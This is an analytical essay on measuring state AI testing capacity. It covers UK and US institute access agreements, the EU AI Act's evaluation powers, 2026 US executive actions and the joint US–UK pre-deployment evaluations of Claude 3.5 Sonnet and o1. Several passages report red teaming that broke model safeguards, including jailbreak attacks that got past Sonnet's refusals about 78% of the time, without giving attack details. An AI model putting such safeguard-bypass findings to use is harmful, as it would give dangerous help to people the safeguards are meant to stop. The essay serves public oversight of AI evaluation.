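# Model Access Agreements and Joint Evaluations as Indicators of State AI Testing Capacity

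## What government AI testing involves and what an indicator of it must show

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a small number of companies build and usually keep on their own servers. A government that wants to examine such a model before its release therefore needs the developer's cooperation. The developer usually grants access through an agreement that lets a government body run tests. These agreements are mostly voluntary, and some are memorandums of understanding, which state an intention to cooperate but normally create no enforceable duty. Occasionally, governments conduct joint evaluations, in which two or more of them examine the same model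 and share their methods or findings. Observers treat agreements and joint evaluations as signs of how well a state can test AI because they have dates and signatories and are easy to count, but how reliable these signs are depends on what the testing involves.

### The British and American institutes

The United Kingdom moved first, announcing a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023. In November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the Taskforce's research team into a permanent AI Safety Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission of minimizing surprise from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public, but it would not be a regulator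 or have responsibility for decisions to release a model. A year later, *Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, described the mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of AI safety and reported a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, and the abbreviation UK AISI is used for both names.

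The American counterpart is on its third name. In 2023 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, to be housed in its measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). It was running by February 2024 under Elizabeth Kelly, who promised "an entirely new U.S. government capacity" to test frontier models before deployment (Washington Technology, *Balancing innovation and safety*, 2024). Kelly also told a think-tank audience that "we're not a regulatory organization" (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). In June 2025 the Trump administration remade the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), directing it to focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical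 weapons, and to assess adversaries' AI systems as well (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). Lutnick had said in May that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The body was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, around the time of an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list of duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The body is called CAISI below because most of its published work carries that name.

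### What evaluators do with a model

The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions. In October 2026, Scale AI released one called DualChem, which it built under a research agreement with CAISI. It has 600 expert-written questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale keeps the questions private because a model that has been trained on them can score well without having the skill. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the best of roughly 30 models got about 67% right, and models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use. A question set can also track change over time. The AI Safety Institute (2024) found that language models' scores on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

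A model that correctly answers questions about an attack may still be unable to carry one out, so evaluators also test models as agents. They connect the model to tools such as a web browser, add software that lets it work through many steps, and set it a task inside a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from real systems. Many of these tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, which the agent passes by finding a string of text hidden on a target machine. Evaluators can award partial marks for intermediate steps to see how close a model is to completing the whole task.

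Other tests need people. In expert red teaming, specialists check whether the model gives dangerous help, either by taking it through the known steps of a crime or by giving it a broad goal and watching how far it gets. They also attack its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. In work with the firm Faculty AI before the 2023 summit, the AI Safety Institute found that basic prompting broke some models' safeguards immediately, and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Uplift studies are even slower. They resemble randomized trials, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others use ordinary tools such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

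The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* arranges these methods in tiers. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they reveal something worrying, a standard round follows, which takes another one to two weeks and includes hand-tailored work to draw out the model's abilities and some expert probing. Full red teaming, perhaps with an uplift study, can take several more weeks. The institute described this scheme as an ideal it was working toward. It also did not know how often light tests would miss what heavier ones would catch, which matters if the light tests determine whether the heavier ones are run.

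These tests do not certify any model as "safe", because the science is too young, according to both the founding paper and the institute's later accounts. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since a better-equipped tester or a patient criminal might have found it.

### Testing capacity as a chain

Testing capacity is a government's ability to obtain a model in a useful form and in time, test it competently and safely, and use the result. It requires all of these parts, and each can fail independently of the others.

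Governments largely depend on the developer for access to a model, unless the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for a version that the developer has not trained to refuse, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and access for fine-tuning, which is extra training on a chosen task. Without these, a refusal is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or the safeguards may be hiding it. Evaluators also need enough time with the model before release, known as the access window. AISI makes better use of this window by writing its tests, and even the outline of its report, before the model arrives.

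The government also needs staff with a range of skills. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists separate teams for agent security, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, measurement in real-world settings, and partnerships. None of them was hiring at the end of September 2026. The staff need tests that follow a plausible route to harm, and they need skill at elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that a test shows the most it can do. They need computing power, and UK AISI has priority on a national research resource that includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. They also need a secure place to work, because they handle an unreleased commercial product and notes on how to get dangerous help out of it. UK AISI gives every major developer and every pre-release exercise a code name and limits access to named lists of staff.

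AI testing includes interpreting the scores. A score of 60 percent on a biology test means little unless the evaluator knows how a trained biologist or a novice with a search engine does on the same questions. The AI Security Institute says it cannot turn test results into risk assessments without rigorous models of how harm would occur.

The last link is delivering findings to someone who can act on them. Neither institute was set up to block a release, so a finding has an effect only if a developer, a minister or another agency acts on it. This link is unsettled in the United States. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that its officials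 had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting more directly to the president's staff might speed decisions, but critics quoted by ABC News feared that it might also give someone the chance to soften findings on the way.

Because the links depend on one another, the weakest one mostly determines capacity. Doubling the computing budget does nothing for a team that receives the model two days before launch, and six weeks of access is of little use for assessing biological risks if the team has no biologist. The middle of the chain allows some flexibility. Skilled red teamers, for instance, can break safeguards that a developer has left on, though this uses up days of the access window. There is almost no flexibility at the two ends, because skill cannot make up for having no model to test or for a report that nobody with authority reads.

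### What a count of agreements would have to do

Measuring governments' capacity to test AI helps show which of them have kept their promises. At Bletchley in 2023, a number of countries and the leading AI companies recognized the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. At Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union accepted that governments have a role in defining the capabilities that would be unacceptable without safeguards. Measurement also helps governments decide whether to trust each other's results. By late 2024 there were ten institutes on the British model, according to Ilott and Leung, and a country that plans to rely on another's test results should know how good the other's testing is.

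Nobody can observe testing capacity directly, so comparing states requires an indicator. One of CAISI's teams checks AI benchmarks for construct, predictive and statistical validity, and the same checks apply to a count of agreements. The count has construct validity if it measures testing capacity rather than something else, such as the size of a country's market or the presence of developers' headquarters. It has predictive validity if states with more agreements catch a larger number of dangerous capabilities, or catch them sooner. Statistical validity depends partly on how large the counts are. With only a few frontier developers in the world, most states will score between zero and five, and a difference of one may depend on whether the person counting includes a lapsed memorandum.

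A count of agreements can err in either direction. It can overstate capacity, because a state may have agreements and test little. An agreement covers the first link in the chain, or at best the first three, and does not provide staff. In February 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute had two dozen researchers and a commitment from the leading companies to work with governments on testing, but it said that it still could not evaluate every released model. Signing agreements also costs much less than building a laboratory, so a government that expects to be judged by the count can easily raise it.

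A state may also test well without any agreements. It can run any open-weight model on its own computers, and it can test a released model as a paying customer. NIST's list of CAISI's output includes evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models with published weights. Such evaluations require most of the same skills as pre-release tests, but a count of agreements leaves them out.

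A count of access agreements still has some value, because an agreement may be weak evidence that the developer thought the testing team competent. A developer has little reason to give an unreleased model to a team that might leak it or has nothing useful to report back. The evidence would be stronger if developers did not also have political reasons to sign.

How two states compare can depend heavily on the measure used, as a hypothetical example shows. Five developers are each about to release a model. State A has agreements with all five, each giving it one week of API access, in which evaluators send inputs to the model on the developer's servers and read the outputs. State B has an agreement with one developer, which gives it six weeks of access with the safeguards off.

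| Measure | State A | State B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 5 | 1 | A |
| Models tested before release | 5 | 1 | A |
| Total weeks of access | 5 | 6 | B |
| Longest time with any one model | 1 week | 6 weeks | B |
| Tests with safeguards off | None | 1 | B |

Based on UK AISI's timings, A can run the light, automated tests on each model but may struggle to check and report the results before the week ends. B, which tests a single model, has time for the light and standard rounds and much of the intensive one.

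Suppose now that exactly one of the five models has a dangerous capability. A tests all five, so its chance of finding the capability is *p*, the chance that a one-week test reveals it. B finds it only if the one model it tests is the dangerous one (probability *w*) and its deeper test works (probability *q*), so B has the higher chance whenever *w* × *q* is greater than *p*. If all five models are equally likely to be the dangerous one, *w* is 0.2, and with *q* at 0.9 B's chance is 0.18. That is lower than A's chance if A's short tests succeed 30% of the time, but higher if they succeed only 10% of the time, which could easily happen if the evaluators spend most of the week getting around refusals. If B's one agreement is with the developer of the most advanced model, so that *w* is more like 0.6, B's chance is 0.54, which is higher than A's in both cases.

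This assumes that the two states have equally good staff. If B gave its six weeks to three people who had never tested a model for biological risk, *q* might fall so far that A would come out ahead again, even though nothing in the table would change.

Whether A or B has better kept a promise to test the next generation of models depends on what was promised. If the promise was to test models across the field, A has. If it was to find out before release what a model could do if misused, B has a good claim for the one model it examined, but none for the other four. The understanding reached at Bletchley would support either reading.

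## What the access agreements say and how they are counted

The agreements of the two imaginary states compared above had known terms, including the number of weeks and whether the safeguards were on. Such details are seldom available for real agreements. Governments mostly announce these agreements in press releases, so counts of them are usually based on the announcements.

### The American memoranda of 2024

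On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced two memoranda of understanding, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

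Little else is known about the terms, because no full text of either memorandum appears to be public. The announcement does not define a "major new model", which matters when companies update a model several times a year under the same name. Access before release could begin two months or two days ahead. It could be an ordinary API connection with every safeguard running, or a version of the model that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. The institute also did not announce how long the arrangement would last, whether it could publish its findings without the company's consent, or what would happen if it found something dangerous and the company still wanted to release the model.

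On the last point, probably nothing would follow automatically. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements", and the institute had no power to stop a release. The other gaps are harder to interpret. A short press release may leave out terms that the documents contain, and a company is unlikely to hand over an unreleased product without some rules on confidentiality. But an outsider cannot tell from the public record whether Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to the same terms, so giving each memorandum one point means assuming that they did.

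The memoranda outlasted the administration that negotiated them. In 2024, NIST presented the evaluations as building on President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the work continued. That September, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI and UK AISI had looked for security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had described concrete improvements as a result. An agreement with no enforceable duties can evidently produce useful work as long as both sides want it to.

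### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced three more agreements on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, has more detail than the one from 2024. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. (TRAINS stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security.)

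These details affect testing capacity in several ways. With a model that has no safeguards, evaluators don't have to interpret refusals. In a classified setting, they can test a model against knowledge that the government would never put in an ordinary question set, such as knowledge about weapons design. The taskforce can lend CAISI expertise that a small office cannot keep on its own staff. But "frequently" describes a habit, not a term of the agreements, so one developer could hand over a model without safeguards while another does not, and each agreement would still add one to the count.

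CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match instructions from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The stated purpose changed from the safety risks and ways to mitigate them that the institute wrote about in 2024 to national security and the government's understanding of "the state of international AI competition", which CAISI wrote about in 2026. A count of partnerships would not reflect this change, because the same two existed before and after it.

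Five developers had American agreements in May 2026. There were seven agreements if one counts the original memoranda and their renegotiated versions separately.

CAISI said in the same announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. This is better evidence of capacity than the number of agreements signed, since it refers to completed work. If CAISI did all the evaluations after the first memoranda, it averaged about two a month. But the total includes assessments made after release as well as before, and CAISI did not define an evaluation, so one model tested for cyber, biological and chemical risks might count once or three times. CAISI has also published very few of the evaluations, so outsiders cannot work out the definition from examples.

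The number of developers with announced CAISI testing agreements rose from two on 4 May to five on 5 May. CAISI's staff and methods were presumably the same on both days, and it had already completed the 40 evaluations. It may have tested models from the new signatories before they signed, since it described the new agreements as building on earlier partnerships. The increase reflects the timing of a press release, and perhaps that CAISI could expect more models in future.

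Announcements can also disappear from government websites. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the Commerce Department had removed its page about the three agreements within a week. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site, and the department did not immediately explain why. Anyone counting agreements from the department's website while the page was down would have missed three of the five, although there was no sign that any had ended.

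### Britain's access came before its memoranda

In Britain, a political promise of access came before any published agreement. In June 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research. The companies were slow to act on this commitment, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not let the British institute test their models before release.

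When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that the UK AI Safety Institute had tested the model before its release and had already shared the results with the US institute, under a memorandum between the two governments. Anthropic did not sign a memorandum with the British government until eight months later, and it had no announced agreement with the US institute at the time. A count of agreements with developers on that date would therefore have given both countries zero.

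The UK government has since signed memorandums with at least three developers: Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. The first two mainly cover what the government calls AI opportunities, meaning the use of AI in public services and the wider economy and, in OpenAI's case, investment in infrastructure. In both, the parties intend to continue existing testing work, and OpenAI also agreed to share more technical information with the AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind's partnership with the government is similarly broad, but the company signed a separate memorandum with the institute on safety research, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. It had already been giving the institute models to test for some time.

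None of these British documents is mainly an agreement to let the government test models before release. The British government published the text of its memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI, but they have little to do with testing. This makes the two countries hard to compare, because the text of the American memorandums, which are about testing, is not public.

The British institute's access depends instead on the companies' goodwill and on its usefulness to them. It began without any legal power to demand a model. In 2024, Ilott and Leung reported a plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. The statute could grant that power, but it could also establish the institute and define its duties without giving it power over companies. Without that power, the government has no legal remedy if a developer declines to provide a model or access stops for some other reason, so the hold on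 UK access in September 2026 matters to any judgment of British capacity.

### The European Union's right to evaluate

The European Union has done this through legislation. Article 92 of its Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models. The office can do so to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It can also evaluate models to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

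The AI Office first consults a board of representatives from the member states, and it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about the model and its safeguards. The Commission can then request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must give its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 101, a developer that fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

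The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, including Article 92 and fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act provides a much firmer basis for access than a memorandum. It specifies who may request access, on what grounds, and the penalty for refusing, details that the American announcements leave open. But it is a poor substitute for a pre-deployment agreement because it does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the right to evaluate a model generally begins only once the public can use it. The AI Office also needs staff who can analyse the source code.

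More than two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code sets out ways to meet duties under the Act. Someone counting carelessly might include its signatories as parties to access agreements. That would move the EU from last place to first by a wide margin, even though no company hands over a model by signing.

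### Voluntary access under pressure

American access looked entirely voluntary in May 2026 but became harder to classify on 2 June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the government would help to choose. The White House finished the framework in August but has not published it.

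The 30 days is a maximum, so testers may get less time. It is counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft set the window at 90 days. By UK AISI's timings, 30 days would be enough for the light and standard rounds of tests but would leave little time for several weeks of red teaming or an uplift study, which could have fit into 90 days. The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

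The order also moved much of the authority over American testing away from CAISI, which in May had described itself as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, now decided which models were covered, while CAISI's parent body, NIST, had a consulting role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director would both set the standard and judge models against it, with nobody outside to catch errors. A count of CAISI's agreements would not show this change, because the number stayed at five.

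Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. But the advocacy group Protect Democracy alleges in a lawsuit over the government's AI rules that public access to both models stopped worldwide, and that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the bureau had never before used this export-control authority to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 returned first for a limited set of "trusted partners", whose names the government has not released, and on 30 June the bureau lifted the controls on both models.

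Anthropic was one of the first two companies to sign a memorandum with the US institute, and its updated memorandum was in force in May. Signing therefore did not protect a developer from an order to withdraw its models from public use. It is also unclear what, if anything, the testing contributed to the decision. The government might have acted on a test result, on a finding that arrived too late to affect the release, or on information unrelated to CAISI. Each possibility would support a different view of US testing capacity.

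Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI made its next release, GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it launched a preview for a small group of partners instead. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". OpenAI nevertheless saw the limited launch as the best way to work with the administration toward wider access. In early July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

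Officially, all of this is voluntary. Under Section 3(c) of the order, the section cannot be read to authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the order creates no penalty for a developer that does not join the framework. On this view, OpenAI agreed to a request, and the action against Anthropic was a separate use of export law.

Critics of different political leanings think the label no longer fits. Lawfare reported that some people worried even before the signing that voluntary review could become licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, recalls that its author called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime when Trump signed it, and says the treatment of the two companies confirmed that view. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*,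 from the liberal Center for American Progress, makes the case more fully. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it argues that the government now effectively decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it, and that every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

The disagreement is about whether a developer can decline and release its model anyway without suffering consequences. The June events are suggestive but do not settle this, because no developer refused outright. Anthropic already had a testing agreement, so its case does not show that the government punishes companies for refusing to sign one. OpenAI's case is better evidence for the critics, since the company changed a planned launch and waited for approval, much as it would have under a licensing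 system, and said publicly that it disliked the process.

In *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, Hale (2026) reported on 24 June that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review and that the White House was urging Meta to do the same. If Meta signed after that, its signature would show that the government had leverage over it, but would be much weaker evidence that Meta thought the government's testers were competent. A count of voluntary agreements is useful partly because signing voluntarily suggests that a company thinks the testers are competent.

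The last American document of this kind in 2026 is an "agreement" only in a loose sense. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies committed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. None of these commitments gives a government body access to a model. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. As of November, according to ABC News, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they did.

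### Three ways of counting

How the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union compare depends on which of these facts one counts. The table uses three reasonable counting rules. The first counts developers that have signed a bilateral agreement with the government on AI testing or safety cooperation. The second counts developers whose models the government is publicly known to have tested before release. The third counts legal rights to demand access to a model.

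| Rule | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with signed agreements | 5 | 3 | 0 | US, UK, EU |
| Developers with models tested before release | At least 2, probably 3 | At least 3 | None known | UK and US close or tied, then EU |
| Legal rights of access | 0 | 0 | 1 | EU, then US and UK tied |

The American count includes five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Adding Meta would make six. Counting the September accord would add both Meta and Nvidia, for a total of seven, although the accord has nothing to do with government testing. The British count includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the rule admitted only agreements whose main purpose is to give the government models to test, the American count would stay at five and the British count would fall to zero, or to one if the research memorandum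 with Google DeepMind qualified. Such a low British count would be odd, because Britain was testing unreleased models before the United States had signed any agreement.

The American lead disappears under the second rule. The British institute has had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. The public evidence for the United States is firm for Anthropic and OpenAI but somewhat weaker for Google, because Hale mentioned Google's submissions without saying which models they were or when the government received them. These figures are minimums. CAISI's 40 or more evaluations may well include unreleased models from all five of its partners, which would restore the American lead, but CAISI has not named the developers. The second rule comes closest to measuring what a reader wants to know, but it is the hardest to apply because of this secrecy.

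The third rule puts the European Union first because of a power that took effect in August 2026 and mostly concerns models already on the market. It gives the United States the same score as Britain, which understates what the American government can do. Export controls let that government restrict who receives a model but do not give it a right to examine one. Still, a government that can make a company withdraw a model in 90 minutes is well placed to ask that company for early access to the next one. If the rule counted means of pressure as well as formal rights, the United States would have a strong claim to first place.

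The comparison depends on the date nearly as much as on the counting rule. Under the first rule, the counts for Britain and the United States were both zero in July 2024. The United States led by two at the end of August. Britain drew level in July 2025 and went ahead in December, when it signed with Google DeepMind. It stayed ahead until CAISI announced three agreements on 5 May 2026.

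## The two published US–UK evaluations of unreleased models

In November 2024, the United States had signed agreements with two developers and Britain had signed none. That month, the two countries' institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. In December they published another such evaluation, of OpenAI's o1. The British institute did much of the testing for both. The reports describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to judge the quality of the work, which a list of signed agreements does not allow.

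The scores are now out of date. UK AISI gave the two models tasks in planning and carrying out cyberattacks, and both failed every task that required more than a beginner's skill. By July 2026, four publicly released models had completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The 2024 reports are still useful as evidence of how well two governments could test a model at the time.

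### How the testing worked

In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they had "a limited period of access" to the model before its release. They did not publish how long they had access to either model.

Staff first ran the model on a development set, a group of practice tasks kept separate from the scored ones. They read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that made the model seem weaker than it was, and corrected the prompts and computer environments before running the full set of tests. The separation matters because evaluators who adjust their prompts on the scored tasks can get a score that the model would not reach on new ones.

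Staff did one full run with Sonnet, then fixed a few bugs in the test tasks. The early version of o1 took more work. It often made mistakes when calling software tools and formatting its output, so it could fail a hacking task for reasons unrelated to hacking. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the first full run, so staff went back to the development set to reduce them further, then ran everything again.

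Most of the tests ran the model as an agent. In each round, the evaluators' software showed the model the task and a record of what it had done so far, then ran the command it gave in reply. This continued until the model succeeded or reached its limit, which was 100 messages in the American cyber tests.

Both developers received the initial findings before release, when they could still act on them. Anthropic released Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes' report followed on 18 December. Neither report records any change to a model or launch plan in response to the findings.

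### What "joint" meant

US AISI and UK AISI ran "separate but complementary tests", according to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Each institute chose and ran its own tasks and wrote up the results under its own name. They worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

The US and UK institutes used the same basic design for their agents. The US institute also adapted two public benchmarks to run on Inspect, a testing framework that UK AISI had made freely available in April 2024. Both institutes compared the new models with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison.

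The two teams generally did not repeat each other's tests, so the reports contain little evidence on whether they would have got the same score on the same task. Their tests were most alike for Sonnet's safeguards, where both took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and used one attack method that UK AISI had developed. But they measured different things. The UK team counted how often the model complied, which was about 78% of the time on a single attempt. The US team rated how helpful the model's answers were from 1 to 5, and at least half scored 4 or more. Both results suggest that attacks often got past the safeguards, but neither confirms the other's figure.

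Each section carries one institute's name, so anyone counting joint evaluations can assess the two countries separately, without a strong partner's work concealing a weak partner's.

### The cyber scores

UK AISI used 47 capture-the-flag challenges. Fifteen came from a public competition, and UK AISI staff and outside experts in offensive hacking wrote the other 32 privately. Expert reviewers rated the skill level each challenge required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers had collected from four competitions.

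The main measure was Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, so a task it solves 10% of the time has a 65% chance of counting as solved. This is a sensible way to measure hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. However, Pass@10 doesn't distinguish between a task solved once by luck and one solved on all ten attempts.

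| Test, scored by Pass@10 | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model for Sonnet | o1 | Best comparison model for o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, non-expert level | 90% | 82% (earlier Sonnet) | 79% | 90% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| UK, apprentice level | 36% | 29% (earlier Sonnet) | 46% or 36% | 46% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| US, Cybench | 32.5% | 35% (earlier Sonnet, o1-preview) | 45% | 35% (upgraded Sonnet, o1-preview) |

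The institutes published two figures for o1 at apprentice level. The findings at the front of the cyber chapter give 46%, the same as the upgraded Sonnet. The detailed results and the shorter web summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, give 36%. The lower figure has more support, but UK AISI said that there were 13 tasks at this level, and no whole number out of 13 comes to 36% (four is 31% and five is 38%). Five out of 14 does, and the previous month's Sonnet report had 14 such tasks, so someone may have divided by the old total. The upgraded Sonnet solved six tasks, and o1 solved five if that explanation is right, or six if the 46% figure is.

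Several of the score gaps in these reports amount to a single task. At apprentice level, the upgraded Sonnet completed five of 14 tasks (36%) and the earlier one completed four (29%). On Cybench, the upgraded Sonnet trailed by 32.5% to 35%, or 13 tasks out of 40 against 14. The institutes reported standard errors to show how much a score might change with a different sample of tasks. For a score of 36% on 14 tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. The institutes warned that the smaller differences could fall within the margins of error.

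The largest gap on Cybench was between o1, which solved 18 tasks, and the upgraded Sonnet, which solved 14. That is a difference of 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 if we treat the two scores as independent. But the models attempted the same tasks, so it is better to compare them only on the tasks that exactly one of them solved. There were four, and o1 solved all of them. If the models were equally good and each of these tasks was equally likely to be solved by either one, the same model would solve all four one time in eight. This is weak evidence that o1 was better at Cybench.

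Three of o1's 18 successes were cryptography challenges that no comparison model solved. Out of ten attempts at each, o1 succeeded ten times on the first, three times on the second and once on the third. The first result reflects a real difference between o1 and the other models, but if o1's true success rate on the third challenge was 10%, a second run of ten attempts would have had a 35% chance of producing no successes.

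The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet for both reports, first as the new model and then as a comparison, which allows a rough check on these results. At apprentice level, it completed five of 14 tasks in the first report (36%) and six of 13 in the second (46%). On Cybench, it rose from 13 tasks to 14 while the earlier Sonnet fell from 14 to 13, reversing their order within a month. These were not exact repeats, since the first run used a pre-release version of the upgraded model and the institutes had since modified their agents. Still, one model's apprentice-level score moved by ten percentage points, as much as the gap between o1 and Sonnet in the web summary.

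More tasks would have helped. For scores of around 40%, again treated as independent, a 10-point gap equals two standard errors at about 190 tasks. Comparing models task by task reduces that number, but it would probably still be well above 14. Realistic hacking challenges take a long time to write, and the people who can write them are scarce and expensive, so the number of good tasks an institute has is a sign of its capacity.

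The models also ranked differently on the two countries' tests. On Cybench, o1 did better than the upgraded Sonnet, but on the British challenges it did worse at non-expert level and no better at apprentice level. A government relying only on the American results might have concluded that o1 was the best AI model yet at hacking. With both sets of results, the institutes concluded more cautiously that o1 was largely on a par with existing models, apart from its advantage in cryptography. This is a good argument for joint evaluation, provided the partners bring different tests.

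### Biology, software and safeguards

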